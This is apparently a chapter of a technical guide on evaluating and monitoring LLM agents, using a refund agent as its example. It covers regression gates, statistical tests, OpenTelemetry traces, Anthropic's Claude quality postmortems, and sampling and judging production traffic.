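Repeated trials of the same task aren't independent. Ten tasks with five trials each give 50 results, but if the agent finds one task impossible, its five failures provide no more information than one. Treating all 50 results as independent makes the overall result look more precise than it is. Averaging the trials for each task, then calculating the standard error from the ten averages, avoids this problem. Tasks that resemble each other need the same treatment. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the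 correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

More trials can't fully replace more tasks. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one trial per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even unlimited trials would reduce it only to about 6.6, because the questions are a sample of everything users might ask. Repeating the same 198 questions is enough to check whether the agent still handles them, but a team that wants to predict how customers will fare needs more questions.

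### How large a fall to tolerate

Suppose the shop tests each version 50 times, finds no statistically significant fall, and releases the new one. With a standard error of 6 points, the test would usually miss a real 5-point fall. If a gate blocks only on a significant fall, a team can therefore get a worse agent through more easily by running fewer trials.

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The team must choose this margin before seeing any results. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines it as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. The new version passes only if the 95% interval for the difference includes no fall as large as the margin, which makes a larger fall unlikely.

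A gate's decision can depend on whether its rule considers only the measured difference or also the interval around it. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a change on three models with a margin of 2 points. All three met the margin on the measured difference alone. But for one model, Kimi, the interval reached down to −5 points, so the data couldn't rule out a drop well beyond the margin.

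This rule has the opposite weakness, because a small test will block good versions. With 50 trials per version, the interval extends about 12 points either way, so an unchanged agent would usually fail any reasonable margin. *Stateful CARS* (2026) reports this problem with 15 customer service tasks, six runs and a margin of 10 points. Four of the six runs failed the test because their intervals were too wide. The paper concludes that the test would need ten to a hundred times as many tasks.

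Bhardwaj's gate returns "inconclusive" when there are too few trials to decide, so missing evidence doesn't count as a pass or a fail. The team can then run more trials or let a person decide. For example, if the required pass rate is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 90% of its trials gets an inconclusive result after 50 or 100 trials but passes after 200.

### Many suites and early stopping

A company may have separate suites for tasks such as refunds, address changes and complaints. If it checks 20 independent suites, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will raise a false alarm 64% of the time. Holm's correction deals with this by ranking the suites from lowest to highest p-value, which is the chance of seeing a fall at least that large if nothing had changed. The lowest p-value has to be below 5% divided by 20, the next below 5% divided by 19, and so on until one misses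 its limit. With the correction, each suite needs a larger fall to block a release.

Kübler and colleagues compare other ways to combine suites. Pooling all the tasks into one test works best when a change does slight damage everywhere. If the damage is concentrated in one suite, as is more likely after an edit to the refund instructions, the best method is to test only the worst suite and correct for having selected it. A company can also choose in advance the few suites that can block a release and use the rest only for diagnosis.

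A gate can save trials by stopping once the answer is clear. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for this in the 1940s that keeps a running score. Suppose the gate must decide between a pass rate of 90% and one of 80%, with a 5% risk of wrongly failing the agent and a 10% risk of wrongly passing it. The score starts at zero, each success subtracts 0.12, and each failure adds 0.69. The agent passes if the score reaches −2.25 and fails if it reaches +2.89, so 20 straight successes or five straight failures from the start would end the test.

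For this example, Bhardwaj reports that a fixed test needs 109 trials, while Wald's method needs an average of 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has regressed. The figure of 34 looks too low, because Wald's formulas give about 54 in both cases, which is still roughly half as many as the fixed test. The average rises to about 80 if the true rate is near 85%, because the results then don't consistently support either conclusion.

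A team can't run an ordinary significance test after every trial and stop as soon as it shows a fall, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. *CELEUS* (2026) uses intervals that stay valid whenever the team stops. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes Bayesian stopping rules, which update a probability estimate after each result, and points out that the tasks must run in random order. If the easy refunds came first, the gate might stop before it reached the hard ones.

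### A gate for the refund agent

The shop could combine these methods as follows:

```
trigger: any change to instructions, tools, model, settings or code;
         also every night
tasks:   100 regression tasks, 5 trials each, on the old and new versions

1. If the new version refunds the wrong order or skips the identity
   check in any trial, block.
2. For each task, subtract the old pass rate from the new one.
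3. Average the 100 differences and calculate a 95% interval.
4. If the whole interval is above −5 points, release.
5. If the whole interval is below 0, block.
6. Otherwise, hold: run a further set of trials, its size and rule
   fixed in advance, or ask the support manager.

override: the support manager, in writing, with the results attached
```

In step 1, a single failure blocks the release, which is reasonable because the acceptable rate of paying the wrong person is close to zero. An agent that paid the wrong person once in a thousand trials would fail this step 39% of the time, and the shop would want to know about those errors.

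The table shows what steps 2 to 5 would do if the old version passed each task 90% of the time and the trials were independent.

| True change | Release | Hold | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| 3 points worse | 17% | 51% | 32% |
| 5 points worse | 3% | 30% | 67% |
| 10 points worse | under 1% | 1% | 99% |

This gate uses 1,000 runs and still releases one in six of the versions that are 3 points worse. More trials would improve it, but they wouldn't help if the judge wrongly passes one version more often than the other, an imbalance that *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found among coding agents.

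### Three changes to Claude Code that got through

Anthropic's postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, explains three changes released in March and April 2026 that made Claude Code worse. Each change had passed the company's checks for a different reason.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
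| Old reasoning cleared in resumed sessions | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At the "high" setting, Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to "medium". In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says that internal tests failed to catch any of the three problems, but they had measured this loss, and Anthropic accepted it. Users disagreed with that decision, though most stayed on the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The company later called the change the wrong tradeoff. If Anthropic had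 fixed a margin in advance, it would at least have had to state how much intelligence it would give up for a shorter wait.

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, but the software cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. As a result, Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not reveal the bug.

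The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. More trials of ordinary tasks wouldn't have exposed the bug. The test set needed a task that starts a session, moves the clock forward by more than an hour, continues for several turns and checks whether the agent can still give the reasons for its earlier choices.

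The third change was meant to make Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. It told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the instruction internally for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it with the model. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

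The first set of evaluations could have missed the drop because it lacked the right tasks or had too few trials. Anthropic doesn't give the size of either set, so it's unclear which. If the drop was 3 points from a pass rate of 90%, detecting it with an unpaired comparison would have needed the 1,770 trials per version calculated above. One poor result among many evaluations can also occur by chance, but this drop appeared on two models, and removing a length limit was an easy precaution.

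The three problems affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March and at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

In response, Anthropic plans to run a broad evaluation suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It will limit changes meant for one model to that model. More of its staff will use the exact public version, which should help with bugs like the one in resumed sessions. It is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. In a test of this on the faulty change, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

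Any change that might trade intelligence for something else will also go through a broader set of evaluations, a soak period (a time under observation before wider release) and a gradual rollout. The soak period allows time for slow faults, such as the idle-session bug, to appear. The gradual rollout limits how many users a missed regression reaches and lets the company run an A/B test.

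## What a trace records and what it leaves out

Once a new version is live, the team evaluates it mainly from traces, the records that the agent's software writes as it runs. Depending on the settings, a trace can contain every message and tool call or little more than the model's name and a token count, and a grader that reads traces can assess only what they include.

### A refund as a tree of spans

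A trace consists of spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a call to the model or to a tool. It records when the operation started and ended, what went in, what came out, and further details as named attributes. A span can have child spans for the smaller operations inside it, so the trace forms a tree. The refund for the headphones might look like this once the customer has given the order number and email address:

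```
invoke_agent refund-agent              0.0–9.6 s
├── chat model-a                       0.0–1.4 s   requests order lookup
├── execute_tool look_up_order         1.4–1.7 s   A-1042, $64, March 1
├── chat model-a                       1.7–2.9 s   requests policy
├── execute_tool fetch_policy          2.9–3.1 s   policy text
├── chat model-a                       3.1–4.3 s   requests identity check
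├── execute_tool verify_identity       4.3–4.8 s   email matches
├── chat model-a                       4.8–6.0 s   requests refund
├── execute_tool issue_refund          6.0–7.9 s   A-1042, $64
│   └── POST /payments/refunds         6.1–7.8 s   accepted
└── chat model-a                       7.9–9.6 s   "Your refund is processed."
```

In each `chat` span, the model either requests a tool call or writes a reply. The agent's software runs the tool and sends the result back to the model with the rest of the conversation. The request to the payment system is a child of `issue_refund` because that tool made it. The names of the agent, model and tool spans follow a pattern in the documentation of Honeycomb, a monitoring software company.

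Many systems start a new tree for each customer message, so one run can span several trees. The team then needs a conversation ID to join them. A judge given only the last tree could wrongly fail the agent for skipping an identity check it had made two messages earlier.

### The fields that evaluation needs

The table uses field names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines a common format for monitoring data. They come from its *Gen AI* list, which covers attributes for generative AI, and from its general field for errors.

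| What to record | Field | Use in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent version | `gen_ai.agent.version` | Compare releases |
| Model requested, and model that replied | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Notice when the provider uses a different model |
| Prompt | `gen_ai.prompt.name` | Link failures to a set of instructions |
| Tool arguments and results | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Check the order and the amount refunded |
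| Errors | `error.type` | Distinguish a payment timeout from a bad decision |
| Tokens | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Measure cost and find runs that went in circles |
| Why the model stopped | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Find replies that hit a length limit |
| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Join the trees of one run |
| State of the environment | none | Check the outcome |

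The list includes a prompt's name but not its version, so a shop that edits its refund instructions every week under the same name couldn't tell which wording produced a failure. It should either change the agent version with every edit or add its own field for the prompt version. It also needs its own field for the state of the environment, such as the rows in the refunds table after the run. The model fields won't show an update if the provider keeps the same model name.

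Teams use traces to find the step where a run went wrong, to compare groups of runs, and to give graders evidence. They can compare groups without keeping any text, because they need only a version or route and a score for each run. To find a faulty step or grade a reply, they usually need the messages. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that the conventions treat the content of prompts, replies, tool calls and tool results as opt-in. A team that uses standard tracing with its default settings may therefore have nothing for an LLM judge to read.

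### A shared format that is still changing

A grader written for one set of field names gets no data from traces that use another. OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are meant to prevent this, but they aren't finished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reported that the new repository still had the status "Development" and no official release on August 21. The headlines of Datadog's monthly news through October mention no stable release either.

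Earlier changes were large enough to break a grader. Before version 1.37, each message was a separate event, and long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search. According to the database company Greptime (2026), that version replaced them with three fields, one each for the system instructions, the input messages and the output messages. To avoid breaking existing systems, OpenTelemetry told the makers of older tracing libraries to keep producing the old format unless the user opts in to the new one.

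As a result, some teams believe they are sending traces in the 1.37 format but are sending something older or non-standard, Datadog engineer Zach Groves said in a 2026 conference talk. Two rival formats, OpenInference and OpenLLMetry, add to the confusion. Datadog reports that since May 2026, OpenTelemetry has offered a tool that converts both to its own field names. The shop can check its setup by taking a few recent traces and confirming that the grader can find the order number and amount in each refund call.

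The conventions also define a standard way to store a grader's result. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* specifies an event named `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which should have the span under evaluation as its parent. If the span's ID isn't available, the event can carry the ID of the model's response instead. A verdict on the whole refund would go under the `invoke_agent` span, and a verdict on one reply under its `chat` span:

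```
event:  gen_ai.evaluation.result
parent: invoke_agent refund-agent

gen_ai.evaluation.name:         policy_accuracy
gen_ai.evaluation.score.value:  0
gen_ai.evaluation.score.label:  fail
gen_ai.evaluation.explanation:  Gave the refund limit as 60 days; it is 30.
```

The label is useful because a score of 1 can mean "relevant" in one evaluation system and "not relevant" in another. The event has no standard field for the judge's model or instructions. A team should record both, or it could mistake a change in the judge for a change in the agent.

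### Comparing groups of runs

A fault that affects few customers can barely change an overall average. Suppose 0.8% of refund runs go through a faulty server, where the pass rate is 50% instead of 90%. The overall pass rate falls by only 0.32 percentage points. By the sample size formula used for regression gates, the shop would need to score about 140,000 runs from before the fault began and as many from after it began to detect that fall reliably. If each trace records which server handled the run, the shop can compare servers directly, and fewer than 20 scored runs from the faulty server and as many from the others would probably be enough.

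Traces save work in an investigation only if the team recorded the right field before the problem began. Useful fields include the agent version, the model that replied, the server or region, the customer's language and whether the session had been idle. Checking many fields also produces false alarms, so the team should confirm any suspicious difference on new runs.

Results can differ between groups of runs because one group received harder requests. If the new version went live just before a holiday sale, for example, it may have handled harder refund requests than the old version did. A randomized A/B test removes this problem. Where that isn't possible, the team can at least compare runs of the same kind, such as single-item refunds under $100.

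### Finding the faulty step

Someone can read the refund trace above in a few minutes, but a run with a hundred steps takes much longer. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could read failed runs and find the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They collected the runs from 127 multi-agent systems working on research questions. In a refund run, misreading the delivery date would count as the decisive error if it led to a wrong refusal, but a clumsy greeting wouldn't.

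Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling 184 failures, or nearly half an hour per failure. Each expert was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels before the group discussed them. The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the same errors in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake it found, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. The table averages the results over two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the research question.

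| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log was the best method for identifying which agent caused a failure, but it was worse than guessing at identifying which step did. The best method for finding the step beat guessing by less than three percentage points. On the longest runs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy fell close to zero.

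On automatically generated systems, the step-at-a-time method found the faulty step 25.5% of the time when it was given the correct answer and 15.3% of the time when it wasn't. This suggests that faults are easier to locate in offline tests, where the team knows the correct answer, than in live traffic.

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, asked models to give the location and type of every error in a trace, including errors that didn't cause the run to fail. Annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging needed 30 to 40 minutes per trace and marked 841 errors in 148 traces of web research and coding. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. On web research traces, its accuracy was 55% for location alone and 18% for location and type together. On coding traces, the figures were 24% and 5%.

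The size of the traces was part of the difficulty. Web research traces averaged about 287,000 tokens, and the longest had 7.5 million, while Gemini 2.5 Pro could accept only about 1 million. Three of the eight models couldn't process the coding traces. Much of the length is probably repetition, because each model call can record the whole conversation so far. A run with 50 calls may store the customer's first message 50 times. Giving the judge each message only once would make the trace much shorter without losing any messages.

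Both benchmarks tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would probably score higher. Comparing them still suggests that spotting a mistake is easier than deciding which mistake caused the failure, although the benchmarks also used different models and traces. *TraceSIR* (2026) uses several agents to condense traces, diagnose problems and combine findings from many runs into one report. It was judged on the quality of those reports, which doesn't show how often it identifies the right step.

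Verdicts that are unreliable for single runs can still be useful when combined over many runs. In one of the systems that Zhang and colleagues studied, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the source of the most failures. That is only one system, and a method biased toward naming the web-browsing agent would also have been correct. For the refund agent, it seems safer to use code for whatever it can check, such as whether the refund amount matches the order, and to use a model's diagnoses to decide which of the remaining failures a person should read first.

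### Gaps in the evidence

A trace records what the agent's tools returned, which may differ from what happened. If the payment system takes too long to respond, the `issue_refund` span ends with a timeout error and no result. The refund may still go through ten seconds later. The team can find out whether it did only by querying the refunds table afterward, and can store the result as another span.

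Logged reasoning is also weak evidence of why an agent acted. It is text the model generated, and it may omit something that influenced the model. Some providers don't reveal the full reasoning, and Wang notes that the conventions can't expose what the instrumentation doesn't receive. Reasoning can still give good leads, as when GPT-5.2's mention of a Django release suggested that it had memorized part of a benchmark. But a judge shouldn't conclude from "I have checked the policy" in the reasoning that the agent checked the refund policy; the `fetch_policy` span is better evidence.

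A trace is more useful if it records the exact messages sent to the model, because the user's screen may show something different. For example, a Claude Code bug kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning, but the conversation could still look complete to the user. A trace of the model's inputs would have shown the reasoning disappearing.

OpenTelemetry allows tracing software to shorten or filter messages, which can mislead a judge. Suppose the software keeps only the first 2,000 characters of the refund policy, and the $100 limit comes later. When the agent correctly refers a $140 refund request to a human, the judge may conclude that the agent invented the limit. The software should mark where it cut the text, so that the judge can answer "unknown" when the missing text could matter.

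Whole spans can also be missing. If the team records only traffic through a central gateway to the model, it won't see tools the agent runs locally. OpenTelemetry (2026) warns that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The shop can check for gaps by comparing its refunds table with its traces. If the agent's account issued 500 refunds yesterday and only 470 have a trace, the other 30 need investigation.

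Companies deliberately leave some content out of traces because of privacy rules. Refund conversations contain names, email addresses and sometimes medical or financial details that customers volunteer. OpenTelemetry warns that the message fields are likely to hold personal data. Wang advises companies to decide, before recording any text, where they will capture content, what they will filter out, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who can read it.

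OpenTelemetry's conventions allow a company to store message text separately from the rest of the trace. Most engineers can then see the versions, timings and errors, while only a few authorized people can read the conversations. This protects customers' privacy but slows an investigation when the fault is visible only in the text.

### Three bugs in Claude's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes a case where several of these gaps mattered at once. Three bugs in the systems that run Claude made its responses worse in August and early September that year.

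| Bug | Introduced | Models affected | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | From September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| Errors in choosing the next token | August 25–26 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4–12 |

The routing bug sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got many bad responses while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

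The rates also differed between platforms. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The corruption bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. This mixture of symptoms, platforms and rates looked like random decline.

The third bug was the hardest to reproduce. Claude's software calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks among the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token when running on Google's TPU chips, and added a workaround. In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. The change exposed another fault, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes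 returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests the chip processes together).

The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Even a trace with the full prompt and reply would therefore not have been enough to reproduce the bug. A company using Claude through Anthropic's API couldn't see the batch size or the type of server either, and its traces would probably have shown the same model name and address for good and bad requests.

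Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and initial releases to small groups. These did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a coding agent writes a garbled line and then repairs it, an outcome check passes the run, but the trace still contains the garbled line. Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

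Anthropic's privacy controls slowed the diagnosis because they limit when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Anthropic also had no clear way to connect the complaints to specific changes. When negative reports jumped on August 29, it didn't immediately suspect that day's routine change to the servers. A record of which servers handled each request, alongside a log of every infrastructure change, would have made that connection easier to test.

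Anthropic fixed the routing, reversed the other two changes and switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens, accepting a small loss of speed. It added tests for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also promised tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy, and asked users to keep reporting bad responses.

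The change most relevant to production monitoring was a plan to run quality evaluations continuously on production systems. These evaluations can use stored tasks, so nobody has to read customers' conversations. They also test the routing that customers' requests go through, which tests on a separate system would not. A small suite could still miss a rare fault. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, 50 independently routed test requests would have a 67% chance of all going to the right ones. A larger suite could deliberately send requests to each type of server, but it would also need to include the wrong pairings, such as short requests on servers meant for long ones.

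## Sampling and scoring production traffic

Running stored tasks on the live system can reveal a faulty server, but it can't show that customers have started asking for something new. For that, the team has to score real runs. Code first checks every run, and a selection rule then picks some for closer scoring by an LLM judge or a person. Software combines the scores by version and request type and triggers an alarm if a failure rate rises.

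### Checks in code on every run

After each refund conversation, code can check that the refund doesn't exceed the price of the order, that the identity check came first, and that every successful refund call has a matching row in the refunds table. These checks take very little compute. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that makes no model calls and takes a median of 7 microseconds per trace, while the agent's own model calls take 3.6 seconds.

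The same paper shows how much simple checks can miss. One of the monitor's checks looks for repeated tool errors. When the researchers replaced tool calls with wrong but valid ones, this check flagged 3.2% of the altered runs, compared with 3.5% of unaltered runs of the same tasks. The wrong calls ran normally, so there was no error to detect. A refund to the wrong order would also run normally, and a rule can catch it only by comparing the order number with the one the customer gave.

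Monitoring products such as Grafana let a team run a code check before an LLM judge. If the judge scores only the runs that passed the check, its failure rate omits the failures the check caught, and the team has to add them back to calculate the overall rate.

### Choosing which runs to score

In uniform sampling, every run has the same chance of selection. LangChain's example sampling rate of 0.1 scores about 10% of traces to control costs. Langfuse shows the number of matching records from the past week and the estimated cost of judging them, so the team can lower the rate before switching the judge on. The failure rate in a uniform sample is a fair estimate of the rate in all runs. But if the agent fails 2% of the time, 98% of the judging budget goes on successful runs, and unusual requests such as gift returns may rarely appear in the sample.

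Stratified sampling divides the runs into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. Triggered sampling selects runs that show a warning sign, such as a tool error, a thumbs-down or an unusually long conversation. Many systems combine the two. Example code in a course hosted on Mintlify scores every run with an error, 20% of questions about policy, 10% of questions about inventory and 5% of requests outside the agent's scope.

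Triggered samples contain an unusually large share of failures, which makes them useful for finding faults but misleading as a measure of quality. Suppose the shop has 100,000 runs in a month, and its code flags 5,000 of them as suspicious:

| | Ordinary runs | Flagged runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Sampling rate | 1% | 20% | |
| Runs scored | 950 | 1,000 | 1,950 |
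| Failures found | 19 | 300 | 319 |
| Failure rate among scored runs | 2% | 30% | 16.4% |
| Estimated failures in all runs | 1,900 | 1,500 | 3,400 |

The raw failure rate is 319 out of 1,950, or 16.4%. To correct it, the team divides the failures in each group by that group's sampling rate:

```
estimated failures = 19 / 0.01 + 300 / 0.20 = 1,900 + 1,500 = 3,400
failure rate       = 3,400 / 100,000 = 3.4%
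```

Each ordinary run in the sample represents 100 runs, and each flagged run represents five. One more failure among the ordinary runs would add 100 failures to the estimate. The 95% interval is about 2.5% to 4.3%, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the ordinary runs.

A uniform sample of 1,950 runs would measure the overall rate to within 0.8 points instead of 0.9, but it would contain only about 66 failures to study. Moving about 700 judgments from flagged runs to ordinary ones would narrow the margin to 0.7 points and still find about 120 failures. The team can't calculate the best split until it has rough failure rates for both groups, so it makes sense to start with a simple design and adjust it after the first month.

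Every kind of run needs some chance of being selected. If the shop scored only flagged runs, it would have no data on the 1,900 failures among ordinary runs, and reweighting couldn't recover them. The shop should also save each run's chance of selection with its score, because sampling rates change and one run may match several rules.

Importance sampling gives each run its own chance of selection, based on how suspicious it looks, instead of sorting runs into a few groups (strata). Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested this at Amazon on classifiers. On a set of handwritten digits, combining importance sampling with strata made 100 labels about as informative as 900 random ones. On a breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling because the score used to select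 cases was a poor guide to the model's errors. Adding strata made it better than random sampling there, but made it less efficient on another set of digits. Agents fail in more ways than these classifiers do, so a good score for suspicion may be harder to find.

Very unequal chances of selection can also make the estimate unstable. If the sample includes a failure that had a one-in-10,000 chance of selection, that run gets a weight of 10,000 and adds 10,000 failures to the estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits such weights by mixing some ordinary random draws into the sample. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses an estimator that divides by the sum of the weights in the sample, which makes the result more stable.

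### How rare failures escape a sample

Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong person once in 10,000 runs, and the shop scores a uniform sample of 1,000. The sample has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing even one such failure. In a month with 100,000 runs, about ten customers would be affected, and the shop would probably see none of these failures. It would have to score about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

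A sample without failures doesn't show that the agent never fails. If the true failure rate were 1%, a sample of 300 runs would contain no failures 4.9% of the time, so 300 runs without a failure can't rule out a rate near 1%. More generally, after n runs without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

A small random sample can miss a rare problem even on a very large service. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI analysed a statistical sample of ChatGPT conversations after August 2025 and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. A random sample of 1,000 users would have had a 50% chance of including none of them.

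For rare and serious failures, searching all traffic for a specific sign works better than sampling. For example, code can check all 100,000 runs for refunds that went to a different account from the one that paid for the order. When no exact rule exists, a rough flag still helps. If a flag on 5% of runs caught half of the ten wrong payments, scoring those 5,000 runs would find about five. The other five would remain in the ordinary traffic, where the sample would probably miss them. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same gap in a related method, which makes a model fail more often and then reweights the results. That method can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces.

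### Scoring a run without a known answer

Without a recorded answer, a judge has to work out from the order record and the refund policy whether a refund is due. One such check, which Anthropic calls groundedness, is whether the documents the agent retrieved support what it wrote. Anthropic recommends separate checks for whether the answer covers the key facts and whether the sources are authoritative. A reply based entirely on last year's refund policy would pass the groundedness check and still be wrong.

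A judge can also look for outside evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader with web access that looked for factual errors in replies to prompts representative of ChatGPT's production traffic. People who checked the claims independently agreed with the grader 75% of the time. The agreement rate alone can't show who was right, but OpenAI also inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people had. That supports using the grader, although OpenAI was reviewing its own tool.

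Later events can show whether a run succeeded when that wasn't clear at the time. A customer may reopen the ticket, dispute the charge with their bank, or write again a week later to ask where the money is. These outcomes don't depend on how convincing the agent's message was. But they take time, so a version released on Monday will look better on Wednesday than one whose customers have had a month to complain. The shop should compare both versions over the same length of time, for example by counting tickets reopened within seven days. It will still miss some failures, since a customer who received two refunds has little reason to complain.

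Ratings arrive sooner, but Anthropic describes such feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe problems, and notes that users rarely explain what went wrong. If 10% of customers are unhappy, and 5% of them leave a rating but only 1% of the others do, then 36% of ratings will be negative. This self-selection has the same effect as triggered sampling, but the team can't correct for it because it doesn't know each customer's chance of leaving a rating.

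Behaviour provides evidence about many more users than explicit feedback does. Someone who rewrites most of an agent's draft before sending it probably found it lacking, and someone who asks the same question three times probably didn't get an answer. Abandonment is harder to interpret, because a customer who leaves after "Your refund is processed" may be satisfied or may have given up.

### Scoring every run with a small judge

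The main reason for sampling is that a general-purpose model can be expensive to use as a judge. Some vendors argue that small, specially trained judges remove that reason. Doubleword, which sells model access, puts the cost of judging short answers at about $0.00076 per trace, or $76 for 100,000. Judging a long agent trace costs far more because the judge has to process much more text.

LangChain's *Building a 100x Cheaper Trace Judge with Fireworks* (2026) makes the fullest case. LangChain trained an open model from the Qwen family to detect "perceived error", which means that the user thinks the assistant made a mistake. The signs include corrections, repeated requests and rejected actions. LangChain says that the trained judge costs 10 to 100 times less to run than frontier models. It tested the judge on conversations with two of its own products:

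| Judge | Documentation assistant (178 traces) | Tool for building agents (184 traces) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 90.5% | 83.2% |
| Qwen trained on documentation traces | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| Claude Opus | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.9% | 89.1% |

The trained model did well on a product it had not seen in training, but it beat Claude Opus there by only one trace out of 184. GPT-5.5 did better on the documentation traces. Accuracy also overstates how well every judge in the table detects errors, because only 18% of the traces from the agent-building tool had a perceived error. A judge that never reported an error would score about 82% on them. Most of the labels came from agreement between language models, and people decided only the cases that remained disputed.

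The judge reads the messages but not the tool calls. If the refund agent refunds the wrong order and the customer thanks it, nothing in the messages indicates an error for the judge to report. LangChain says that perceived error doesn't measure correctness.

*Introducing LangSmith Tuned Evaluators, starting with Perceived Error* (Broekhuizen, Karkhanis and Trivedy, 2026) presents LangChain's LLM judge product and reports savings of 82%, or up to 98% for some early customers. The judge scores only conversations with at least two exchanges, which excludes users who give up after the first reply. Results can then take up to 12 hours, so teams can use them to spot trends but not to stop a bad refund.

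Scoring every run removes sampling error but not the judge's own errors. If one run in 10,000 pays the wrong person and the judge wrongly fails 1% of good runs, there will be about 100 false reports for each real one. A cheap judge is probably more useful for choosing which runs to check more carefully. It can score all the traffic, and then a stronger judge or a person can score a larger share of the suspicious runs and a smaller share of the rest. The team then reweights the results to correct for the unequal sampling.

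### Combining scores by version and type of request

A version released just before a holiday sale can look worse than its predecessor because it receives harder requests. Suppose both versions fail 2% of simple refunds and 20% of complicated ones. If the share of complicated refunds rises from 10% to 30% during the sale, the overall failure rate rises from 3.8% to 7.4%.

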